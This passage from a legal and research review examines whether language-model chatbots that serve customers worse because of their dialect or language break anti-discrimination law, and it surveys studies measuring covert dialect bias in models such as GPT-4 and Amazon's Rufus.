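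The test has proved hard to apply even to people. *Multilingual Prospective Jurors* (Ali, 2013) reviewed later challenges to multilingual jurors in California and called the courts' search for pretext arbitrary and flawed.

Sometimes a decision-maker leaves a record of inferring a person's race from their voice. In *Mayse v. Protective Agency, Inc.* (1991), two Black women sued their white former employer in a federal trial court in North Carolina. After first speaking by phone with one of them, Rhonda Mayse, the employer had written "sound good — black?" on her application. The court considered the note in her race discrimination claim, according to a post on the blog OnLabor by Heanue, then a Harvard law student.

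The note shows that someone at the company heard Mayse's voice and wondered about her race. It cannot show on its own that the company treated her worse because of race, since the company hired her and her complaint was about losing the job later. But it helps rebut a common defence. John Baugh, the linguist who telephoned landlords in three dialects, wrote in *Racial Identification by Speech* that many defendants in housing and insurance cases deny being able to tell a caller's race. Courts have accepted that listeners can identify race by voice when prosecutors have relied on such testimony. In *Clifford v. Commonwealth* (1999), Kentucky's supreme court let a white police officer testify that a voice he had overheard during an undercover drug deal sounded like that of a Black man.

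For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to the handwritten note would be a log in which the model labels the customer "probably African American" before it replies. The log would show that the system inferred the customer's race, but not that the lender wanted it to.

### Dialects of English

Fragante's case was about pronunciation, and Garcia's and Hernandez's were about Spanish. The best-known US ruling on African American English, *King v. Ann Arbor* (1979), was about education. Black schoolchildren argued that their school had ignored the language barrier between their dialect and classroom English. King and Rickford call it the first successful case on behalf of speakers of Black English. The judge ordered the district to identify children who spoke the dialect, teach them to read standard English and improve teachers' attitudes to their speech.

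The children sued under the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, which expressly requires schools to act against "language barriers" that keep students from taking part equally. ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, which a borrower would rely on, contain no such phrase. The case is good evidence that a court can treat AAE as a real linguistic system linked to race, but it does not require lenders to accommodate the dialect.

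The EEOC has gone further than most judges. *Race and Color Discrimination* (2006), a section of its compliance manual, treats accent and manner of speech as cultural characteristics that Title VII protects because they can be linked to race, but the manual lacks the force of law. The federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected similar reasoning about hair in 2016, when it ruled for a company that had withdrawn a job offer from a Black woman who would not cut her dreadlocks. The court held that Title VII protects traits people cannot change, but not cultural practices associated with race. A judge who followed that decision could treat AAE as a cultural practice, since many of its speakers also write SAE.

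The comparison with hair isn't very good, because an employee can learn about a grooming rule and decide whether to follow it, while people acquire a dialect in childhood and may not notice every feature of it in their writing. But a hair case is the kind of precedent a lender's lawyer would cite.

### The Finnish credit score

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a lending case involving language in 2018. A credit company had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who lived in the countryside and wanted to buy building materials online. It refused him because of a statistical score, which gave points for sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence according to how often people in each group had defaulted. Women scored higher than men, and native speakers of Swedish, Finland's other national language, scored higher than native speakers of Finnish. The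 man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

He had no record of payment defaults, and the company had not looked at his income or assets. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the tribunal, which found direct discrimination on several grounds. It prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000 if the company disobeyed. The company had argued that it had to assess credit risk and that its statistics were relevant. The tribunal accepted the aim but rejected the method, because the company was judging the man by how other people paid their debts instead of by his own finances.

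ECOA would treat the four factors differently:

| Factor | Finnish tribunal, 2018 | ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Mother tongue | Unlawful | Not listed, so the applicant has to link it to national origin |
| Age | Unlawful | A statistically sound score may use it, if it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over |
| Place of residence | Unlawful | Not listed, so the applicant has to link it to race or another prohibited basis |

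The man would probably have won in the United States too, because his sex lowered his score. The two countries' laws differ on a score that uses mother tongue but not sex. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act names language as a protected ground, so the tribunal did not need to ask whether Finnish was a proxy for ethnicity or whether the man could have used Swedish, and it did not matter that he spoke the majority language.

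### Direct and indirect discrimination in European law

Protection for language came from Finnish law, not EU-wide law. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods and services, including credit, but prohibits discrimination only on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on those grounds. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm shows that the criterion has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

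Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, but its rules of proof favour the customer more. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the lender must prove that none took place. In a US disparate-treatment case, that burden never shifts to the lender. A European lender that could not explain its chatbot's behaviour would therefore be worse off than an American one.

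European courts still require a real link to ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish car-finance company asked a borrower, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, for extra identification because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and its close partner states. The EU's Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, because country of birth is only one of several factors that make up ethnicity. Language is another of those factors, so a lender could argue that language alone does not establish ethnic origin either.

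The same court was more generous to the claimant in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but less than two metres up elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district complained, although she was not Roma. The court held that she could claim because the measure disadvantaged her along with the Roma residents. That reasoning would help a white customer who writes in a dialect associated with a minority, though such a customer's position in US law is less certain.

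The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is due to apply from 20 November 2026. It bars discriminatory conditions for obtaining credit on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including language as well as ethnic origin. Lenders may still offer different conditions when objective criteria justify them. Courts will have to decide whether "language" includes dialect and whether a chatbot's unequal advice counts as a condition for obtaining credit.

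### What US lenders owe customers with limited English

More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than very well. No general federal rule requires a lender to serve them in another language. Regulation B allows a lender to give written disclosures in another language if it provides them in English on request.

Narrower duties usually begin when a business chooses to operate in another language. For example, a company that markets international money transfers mainly in Spanish may have to provide the federal disclosures in Spanish. An FTC rule requires used-car dealers who conduct a sale in Spanish to provide the window sticker on warranty terms in Spanish. California requires businesses that negotiate many kinds of consumer contract primarily in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to supply a translation before the customer signs. The California law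 covers written as well as spoken negotiations, so it could apply to a lender whose chatbot discusses loan terms in Spanish, even if the lender did not plan for this.

In January 2021, the CFPB issued a statement encouraging lenders to serve more customers in languages other than English. It said lenders could start with some languages and products, choose them using evidence such as census data or customers' stated preferences, and expand step by step. It advised them to tell customers clearly, in the customer's language, which parts of the service would not be in that language, such as later documents sent only in English. The statement created no duty to translate and gave lenders no immunity from discrimination claims. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. ECOA did not change, so lenders may still offer service in Spanish, but they can break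 the law if they discriminate within that service.

Federal support for language access has shrunk in other areas too. A March 2025 executive order made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order on access to federally funded services. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money, and advocates had long used its disparate-impact rules to demand interpreters and translations. Banks and colleagues note that the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits under those rules in 2001, and that the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact provision in December 2025. Title VI applied to few ordinary car lenders even before these changes.

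The closest US counterpart to the Finnish decision is a June 2014 settlement with GE Capital Retail Bank, now Synchrony Bank. The bank had offered debt relief to credit-card customers who were behind on their payments, but it excluded those who had asked for communications in Spanish or had addresses in Puerto Rico, even when they qualified. The CFPB and the Justice Department treated this as national-origin discrimination under ECOA, and the bank agreed to provide $169 million in relief to about 108,000 customers. A settlement sets no precedent, but this one shows that federal agencies have regarded a language preference in a lender's files as a stand-in for national origin.

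### Three messages to the same chatbot

Suppose the car lender's chatbot gives three customers the budgeting advice instead of the application link. The first typed her question in African American English (AAE). The second, an immigrant, wrote "I want know how can apply for refinance of car." The third wrote in Spanish.

A borrower who writes in AAE has a good answer to the defence that succeeded against Fragante. The job he applied for in Honolulu depended partly on speech, whereas a borrower only has to make a request understood, and "How I apply to refinance it?" is clear. The lender's best reply would be that the model had actually misread some other feature of the dialect, such as "they be charging fees".

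The lender would also argue that the borrower could have written in SAE. *Gloor* supports that argument only partly, because Garcia knew about the language rule and disobeyed it. The chatbot invited the borrower to type a question without warning her that its help depended on her grammar, so she could not easily have complied.

Her difficulty is proving that the dialect was a proxy for race. Its strong link to race may not be enough for a judge who shares O'Connor's view, and Regulation B's clause on proxies now requires intent. She could try to show that the chatbot gives full help to customers who write in white Appalachian English with just as many departures from SAE, which would make "poor grammar" an unconvincing explanation. A similar drop in help for SAE messages that mention the customer is Black would also point to race.

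The second-language writer has the better argument about choice, because people cannot decide to stop making mistakes in a language they are still learning. But errors can make a request ambiguous, and a lender can reasonably have its chatbot ask what the customer means. Sending budgeting advice is harder to justify when the request is as clear as this one.

The immigrant's link to a protected trait is the weakest of the three. Fragante's interviewers identified his accent as Filipino, but missing words in a typed sentence could come from a speaker of Spanish, Polish or Chinese, or from an American typing in a hurry. The plaintiff would need evidence that the model treats typical learners' errors worse than equally serious typing errors by native speakers. Even then, the lender could argue that the model reacted to weak English, not to national origin.

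The Spanish speaker's claim depends mostly on what the lender offers in Spanish. If the chatbot answers every Spanish message by saying that it works only in English, she probably has no claim. Her claim is stronger if it replies in fluent Spanish but withholds the link it gives to English speakers, because the lender can no longer say that it is unable to serve her in Spanish and needs another reason for giving her less help. If she speaks little or no English, *Gloor* helps her more than it helps the lender, because the court said that language might be immutable for such a person. Kennedy's remarks about Spanish as a surrogate for race and the 2014 settlement both support her argument that the lender used language as a stand-in. A bilingual customer who merely prefers Spanish would have a weaker claim.

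The strongest claim therefore belongs to a customer who cannot write English and gets worse help from a lender's chatbot that works in Spanish. She would still have to answer the objection that the distinction came from the model, not from a person at the lender. A customer who types in African American English (AAE) has the second-strongest claim. That claim would be the strongest if the lender offered no service in Spanish, because the lender already accepts messages in English and AAE is English.

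## Language models' judgments of people who write in African American English

A borrower who claims that a lender's chatbot used her dialect as a proxy for race needs evidence that the underlying model connects the two. The founding study is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models, which predict the next word of a text, tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standardized American English (SAE). They measured what the models predicted about the writers, without ever mentioning race.

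The study is out of date as a description of AI systems. The newest model it tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the others were GPT-3.5 and the still older GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. But later researchers have reused its method and some of its data, so its flaws affect newer work too.

### How matched guise probing works

Baugh telephoned landlords with one request in three voices. Hofmann and colleagues adapted that design to text and called it matched guise probing. It has four steps:

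1. Take two tweets with the same meaning. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE partner begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each tweet into an unfinished sentence about its writer, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to a particular next word, such as "lazy", after each version.
4. Divide the AAE probability by the SAE probability, take the logarithm, and average the result over all the pairs.

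Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the AAE tweet and 0.2% after the SAE tweet. The ratio is 1.5, and its logarithm is about 0.4. A positive average means the model links the word more strongly to AAE, and a negative one means a stronger link to SAE. Because the score is a ratio, a common word does not score higher than a rare one just for being common. The researchers also varied the unfinished sentence, since small changes in its wording can shift a model's predictions.

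The researchers used 2,019 AAE tweets paired with SAE translations, and a sample of 2,000 unpaired tweets, some typical of African American users and some of white users. The translated pairs give more control, but the unpaired tweets are closer to what people really write, because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two sets gave broadly the same results, and the paper's main figures combine them.

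### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 and asked Americans to pick from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. In 1933 the top choices for African Americans were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". The words that GPT-2 linked most strongly to AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Across the models, agreement with human answers was closest for the 1933 survey and almost at chance level for the 2012 version.

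Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in people. This is true of the top five words, since people's top five in 1933 included the less negative words "musical" and "religious". But the ranking shows only which words' probabilities differed most between the two dialects, so a model can rank "dirty" first and still be very unlikely to call anyone dirty.

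The same calculation with 84 occupations instead of adjectives gave an average score of −0.046, meaning that a typical job word was only about 4.5% less probable after an AAE tweet. The models linked AAE most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs with a stronger link to AAE tended to have less prestige, though the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

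For the verdicts, the researchers invented trials in which the defendant's only statement was one of the tweets. They counted whichever outcome the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for how likely it was to produce each word in general.

| Decision | AAE tweets | SAE tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a person accused of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 points |
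| Sentence a murderer to death instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 points |

The tweets had nothing to do with any crime; some were remarks about bad dreams. The rates themselves, such as the 62% conviction rate for SAE writers, therefore mean very little. Only the differences in rates between the two dialects are informative. They ran in the same direction for every model except T5 in the death-sentence test, where the second-smallest of the four T5 versions caused the exception.

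Hofmann and colleagues used texts in Appalachian English and texts containing random errors to test whether the stereotypes came from a general bias against dialects or against departures from SAE. They concluded that neither could adequately account for the stereotypes. This kind of comparison would help the car-loan borrower answer a lender who said the models were only reacting to bad grammar. They also examined eight features of AAE separately, and each evoked the stereotypes, though to very different degrees. These included the missing "is" in "my car loan too high" and the habitual "be" in "they be charging fees".

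### What training on human feedback changed

Developers commonly train a model on human feedback, which means that people judge its answers and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind they prefer. To see whether this removes dialect prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They measured each model's open stereotypes by naming Black people in the prompt, and its covert ones with the tweets. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the words with the strongest links:

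| Model | When the prompt named Black people | When the prompt quoted an AAE tweet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no human feedback | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5, human feedback | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, human feedback | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

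On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the open stereotypes improved from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. So training on human feedback hid the open stereotypes and left the covert ones roughly unchanged. At one point the paper describes models trained this way as having stronger covert prejudice, but the direct comparison doesn't support that. The increase in strength was not statistically significant, and the comparison involved only one pair of models.

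Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of the training data and train models against it, but have no comparable measures for dialect bias. The feedback used in training may even work against AAE. Developers often automate this feedback with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, examines biases against African American Language in such models.

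Larger models predicted African American English text more accurately, so they were more familiar with the dialect, but their covert stereotypes were stronger.

A lender can miss the problem if it relies on a test that only names race. A vendor might truthfully report that its model describes Black and white customers equally favorably, but that result would not show how the model judges customers who write in AAE.

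### Faults in the tweet pairs

The experiment depends on the two tweets in each pair differing only in dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that researchers should not use the pairs for this purpose because of how they were made. The AAE tweets were real. Paid online workers who were not linguists wrote the SAE versions, with instructions to write out abbreviations such as "lol", correct the punctuation and remove emoticons. These changes make a text more formal without changing its dialect.

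The instructions also told the workers to keep all swear words except the n-word, but they often took them out. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found that in more than 10% of cases the AAE tweet contained more of them than its translation. Some workers made much larger changes. One replaced "swerve" at the end of an irritated tweet with a stiff sentence that began "I would request you". A model could reasonably attribute different temperaments to the writers of the tweet and its translation.

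Even the tweet about bad dreams has this problem. Its AAE version spells "because" as "cus", as many SAE speakers do when writing quickly, but the SAE translation uses the standard spelling.

Profanity alone probably can't explain the results. If the translated pairs showed the same 6.6-point gap in convictions as the combined data, and a tenth of them differed in profanity, profanity would have had to raise the conviction rate in those pairs by about 60 points to explain the gap. Formality is a more serious concern because the instructions could affect nearly every pair.

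The unpaired tweets avoid the translators. Harvey and colleagues themselves suggest that ordinary tweets by people who don't write in AAE would make a better comparison, and the unpaired set came from the same collection. But those tweets differ in subject matter, a weakness the paired set doesn't have. The tests of single features are harder to explain away, because a missing "is" is neither rude nor a misspelling.

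Similar results have appeared in data unrelated to these tweets. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested linked dialect writers to negative adjectives and showed the same bias in decisions about them. According to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), the experiment covered seven dialects and ten models, including GPT-5.

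Despite this objection, models very probably did treat writers less favorably for using AAE itself, but 6.6 points is not a reliable estimate of the effect of dialect alone. A lender could also cite the German result to argue that such bias may not be about race. Speakers of Bavarian are not a racial minority, so a model can evidently treat a dialect's speakers less favorably because of its rural or lower-class associations.

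### Rating two texts side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a model judges the two dialects differently when it sees them together rather than separately. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with three newer models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. They had each model rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, instead of measuring the probability of an adjective. Each model rated the tweets alone in one condition and saw both tweets of a pair together in the other.

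The gap is expressed as an effect size, which is the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets alone, they rated Standard American English (SAE) more favorably on nearly every trait, but many of the effects were modest. The gap for "articulate" was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while the gap for "determined" stayed below 0.2.

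The gaps generally grew when models judged the writers side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about half on average and were large for every trait except determination. Other versions of LLaMA did not consistently show this increase, so it may depend on the model.

The faults in the pairs weaken the study by Kondapally and colleagues the most. It asked about the content of the tweet, and the traits with the biggest gaps were articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. A translation with full punctuation and no slang is more polished than the original, and the difference is most obvious when the two are side by side. Some of what the study measures as prejudice may therefore be a fair description of the texts. The lower ratings for intelligence are harder to justify this way.

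They also report a "counterfactual fairness gap", the average size of the difference between paired scores, regardless of which dialect it favours. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the largest gaps when it rated tweets alone, although most of its effect sizes were weak. This suggests unstable scoring as much as a difference in how the model treats the two dialects. A model that scored tweets partly at random would also have a gap above zero, so this measure cannot show prejudice without the effect sizes.

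Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the gaps larger, especially in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which open stereotypes were the favourable ones. But both results can be true, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. Developers may have trained their models to speak well of Black people without doing the same for "African-American Vernacular English".

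The researchers then tried to reduce LLaMA-3.1-8B's bias by training it to give each AAE tweet the score it had given its SAE counterpart. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between AAE and SAE scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. Results were also mixed when it rated tweets side by side. Instructing a model to be fair sometimes worked better but was less reliable.

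If comparing people side by side does widen the gaps, the effect matters most where a system ranks people against each other, such as when an employer uses one to draw up a shortlist. A lender's chatbot usually answers one customer at a time, which is closer to the condition with the smaller gaps.

### Separating race from prestige

Compared with Standard American English, African American English has less prestige and its speakers are mainly Black. A model that rates African American English lower could be responding to either difference, but only race is a prohibited basis for discrimination. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison.

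Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties. They gave the sentences to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured the weight each model gave to words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable".

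Comparing Nigerian Standard English, a formal variety whose speakers are mainly Black, with Standard American English (SAE) helps test whether a model responds to race or to prestige. A model that responds to race should rate writers of Nigerian Standard English below SAE writers, while one that responds only to prestige should rate the two groups alike and mark down African American English (AAE) and Pidgin. Abdullah and Orji found that models attached different stereotypes to different dialects. The comparison between the two standard varieties is the most useful one for a plaintiff, because a lender could attribute a low score for AAE alone to the dialect's lack of prestige.

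Even that comparison is imperfect. Nigerian Standard English also signals that the writer comes from abroad, so a low score could reflect bias based on national origin. National origin is also a prohibited basis, but evidence of that bias would not help an American who writes in AAE. Pidgin differs from SAE much more than AAE does, and many linguists class it as a separate language, so a model may interpret it less accurately.

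The experiment produced more than half a million scores, about 50 for each sentence in each model, all based on the same 260 meanings. That many scores make the measurements precise for those sentences, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would treat other messages.

### From a stereotype to a worse outcome

In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, an AIhub interview (Smith, 2026), Abdullah says that the bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, not in the text it produces, so ordinary tests of its output will miss the bias. That is a good reason for researchers to examine the probabilities, but it is a problem for the plaintiff in a discrimination case, because the 1994 policy statement and the courts look for a difference in how the lender treated people.

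Whether the same stereotype harms anyone can depend on how the deployer built the system. Suppose the car lender's model gives the application link a probability of 95% after the SAE message and 90% after the AAE message. If the software always picks the most probable reply, both borrowers get the link despite the bias. If it picks replies at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, 5 more AAE writers in every 100 go without the link. A tenant-screening program that ranked applicants by the probability of "reliable" would pass the bias on more directly, and an applicant could be refused a flat as a result.

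The tasks are also very different from a lender's work. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the details, and in their trials the model had only a tweet to go on. A loan application contains income, debts and a credit history, so dialect may have little influence, or matter only in borderline cases. The closest real-world example they give is an employer whose screening software reads applicants' social media posts.

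Evidence of these stereotypes is more useful to a borrower who has already shown that the lender's chatbot gives worse answers to messages in AAE. She could cite the experiments to argue that race explains the difference better than grammar does, much as Rhonda Mayse could point to the handwritten note about her voice. The lender would answer that the researchers tested other models, with other instructions, on tweets. She would then need tests of the chatbot's actual replies, like those in which Harvey and colleagues found that Amazon's shopping chatbot gave lower-quality answers to questions in less prestigious dialects.

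## Amazon's shopping assistant and questions asked in different dialects

Amazon's chatbot Rufus helps US customers choose products and track their orders. Harvey and colleagues questioned it through the mobile app, as a shopper would, so their audit covers the whole system, including the parts that look up product pages and customer reviews. Rufus runs on a language model that Amazon built, so tests of other companies' models reveal little about it.

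They looked for quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works less well for some people than for others. A system can cause such harm without stereotyping anyone. The borrower who asks how to refinance and gets a lesson on budgeting has received worse service, whatever the model would have predicted about her character.

### From 30 questions to 720 prompts

The 30 test questions came from Amazon's own announcements, which listed things shoppers could ask Rufus or had already asked it. Most were general, such as "What do I need to make a souffle?" Three were about the customer's own orders, and six were about a particular product, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" For those six, the researchers picked an item from Amazon's search results and opened the chat on its page.

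A program called Multi-VALUE then rewrote each question in African American English (AAE), Appalachian English, Chicano English, Indian English and Singaporean English. The program applies rules based on a database in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features across 51 dialects. Speakers of each of the five dialects except Singaporean English had earlier checked that the program's sentences were grammatical. Including the Standard American English (SAE) original, each question had six versions.

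The researchers also made each version less formal in three stages, first putting it in lower case, then removing the punctuation, then adding typos by doubling, dropping or swapping letters or replacing them with letters from neighbouring keys. Thirty questions in six dialects and four levels of formality, including the original, make 720 prompts.

The researchers typed the prompts by hand from a new account and cleared the chat history each time. Rufus consistently gave the same reply when they repeated a prompt, so they asked each one only once. Chance variation between replies is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps.

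Replies were scored on whether they were unsure or incorrect. A reply was unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed it could not get the information. It was incorrect if it contained a false statement, as when a misspelling of "OLED TVs" led Rufus to describe the vintage look of "Olde TVs". A correct reply to a product question had to point to relevant text on the product's page, and a correct reply about an order had to link to the customer's order list. This scoring detects missing and false answers, but not accurate answers that are less helpful than those other customers get.

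### Results by dialect

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to SAE. It also gave significantly more unsure replies to Indian and Singaporean English. Appalachian and Chicano English showed no significant difference from SAE on either measure.

The result for Chicano English is nearly meaningless because the program changed the prompts so little. Its database lists 32 features for that dialect, only one of them pervasive, compared with 76 for Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive. Many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the SAE originals. Some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers judged the meaning lost and generated new ones.

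Prompts that combined a less prestigious dialect with typos had the highest rates of both unsure and incorrect replies, so Rufus interpreted misspelled questions more reliably when their grammar was standard. Among the prompts with typos, however, the researchers found only one significant difference from SAE, a higher rate of incorrect replies to Singaporean English. That comparison had 30 prompts per dialect, so it could easily have missed smaller gaps.

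### The missing "is"

Most of the clear failures had one cause, a missing "is". Rufus answered 6 of 108 prompts (6%) incorrectly when the product question included the verb, compared with 25 of 36 (69%) when it was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?". It searched for other products instead of reading the product page, perhaps because a question without the verb looks much like the keywords people type into a search box.

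The difference is far too large to be chance, but it comes from few distinct questions. Those 144 prompts are all the versions of the same six product questions. If the program dropped the verb at every level of formality, the 36 prompts contain only about nine different sentences.

Speakers of AAE and Singaporean English often leave out "is". If all 25 failures came from the 240 prompts in those two dialects, the failure rate there would be about 10%. Prompts in Indian English also got more incorrect replies, but leaving out "is" is not common in that dialect, so the extra errors must have another cause.

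Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, found the same weakness in a different task. They rewrote multiple-choice questions in several dialects, and accuracy fell by up to 20%. Three grammatical features could explain most of the loss in multiple dialects: leaving out "to be", using "y'all", and using "it" for "there", as in "it's a bank on the corner". Koenecke worked on both studies, so their findings are not entirely independent.

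Other evidence suggests that AAE often makes little difference to factual answers. *That Ain't Right* (Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on 100 trivia-style questions in SAE, AAE and West African Pidgin English. Switching from SAE to AAE raised the error rate from 45% to 48% for Gemini and from 54% to 57% for ChatGPT, and lowered it from 56% to 55% for Grok, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pidgin raised the error rate by 8 to 13 percentage points, which was significant for ChatGPT and Grok. Gemini's 8-point increase was not significant with so few questions, so the test could not have detected a modest increase in errors with AAE.

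### Generated dialect and natural speech

The Rufus audit used a program to convert SAE sentences into other dialects, rather than using questions people had written in their own dialect. The program inserted grammatical features at fixed rates, such as 60% of the time for a feature that is neither pervasive nor rare, and left most of the vocabulary unchanged. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of bias against text written in AAE, not against Black Americans.

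Natural speech contains far fewer textbook dialect features than the program's questions. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews between AAE speakers and Black interviewers who knew them well. They looked for five features of AAE grammar and found none of them in 37 of the excerpts. The most common feature, a missing "to be", appeared in only 32 of the 500 turns. The program, by contrast, seems to have removed the verb from about three quarters of the AAE and Singaporean product questions.

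If shoppers dropped the verb in 32 of every 500 questions, and Rufus failed as it did in the audit, dropping the verb would raise Rufus's overall error rate on their questions by about 4 percentage points. People may type questions differently from how they talk in interviews, so the real figure could be well above or below that.

Generated text can also understate the problem. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models' scores on reasoning problems fell considerably more when AAE speakers rewrote the problems than when a program inserted AAE features. The two findings are compatible, because people use fewer textbook features per sentence than programs do but also change words, idioms and sentence structure.

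*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real tweets and found that six models tended to continue African American English text in Standard American English. The strongest trigger was a different feature, clauses with two negatives, such as "ain't nobody". The missing "is" may be a particular problem for an assistant that has to tell a question from a product search.

De Timmerman and colleagues also found that models which recognised AAE still replied mostly in mainstream English. This is not necessarily worse service, because a customer who asks about a jacket or a loan needs the chatbot to understand her dialect but doesn't need it to reply in that dialect. The researchers cite a finding that AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably when the replies contained more AAE.

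### One financial question in two languages

In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 consumer-finance questions, ten of them about credit and credit reporting. Each question had 24 versions, which varied the language (English or Chinese), signs of how much the user knew about finance (much or little), signs of the user's assets (many or few) and the way the user asked (directly, with confusion or from a misconception). The key information that a good answer should include was the same in every version.

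GPT-5.4-mini scored answers from five other models, with higher scores for worse answers. A trained finance annotator gave the same score in 80% to 92% of the cases checked, depending on the measure. The table shows the average change in score for four of the differences in wording.

| Change in the question | Weakened or missing substance | Incompleteness | Lack of usable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
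| Chinese instead of English | +0.006 | +0.025 | +0.003 |
| Signs of low financial literacy | +0.094 | +0.094 | +0.060 |
| Signs of few assets | +0.017 | +0.019 | −0.010 |
| Confused instead of direct | +0.045 | +0.045 | +0.041 |

Language made no significant difference, but signs of low financial literacy made every measure significantly worse. That effect was small relative to the models' average scores, which ran from about 1.4 to 2.4 without special instructions. The figures in the table come from 20 of the questions, which the models answered under 55 sets of instructions written to improve the answers. Those instructions may have narrowed the gaps.

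Three of the five models came from Chinese developers, so their good performance in Chinese is not surprising. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), however, reports that every model it covers gave its best answers in English when asked 20 advice questions on subjects such as healthcare and business. A US lender cannot assume from the Chinese result that its chatbot works as well in Spanish as in English.

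A fluent, detailed answer can also apply the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about legal and administrative matters in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English replies were based on US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese replies were based on China's. A customer in Ohio who asks in Chinese about her rights as a borrower could get a confident account of Chinese law. A lender can reduce that risk by stating in the chatbot's instructions that its customers are in the United States.

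The language of a prompt may affect a model's decisions about money more than it affects the model's explanations. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much compensation models would accept for a user's inconvenience. Switching from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. One Llama model that accepted €1 to €10 in English refused anything under €1,000 in Chinese.

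### Users with weaker English

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied people who write to a chatbot in English as a second language. They took real Chinese requests for help with writing tasks and used a model to translate them into English at different skill levels. The levels ran from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the replies on a five-point scale.

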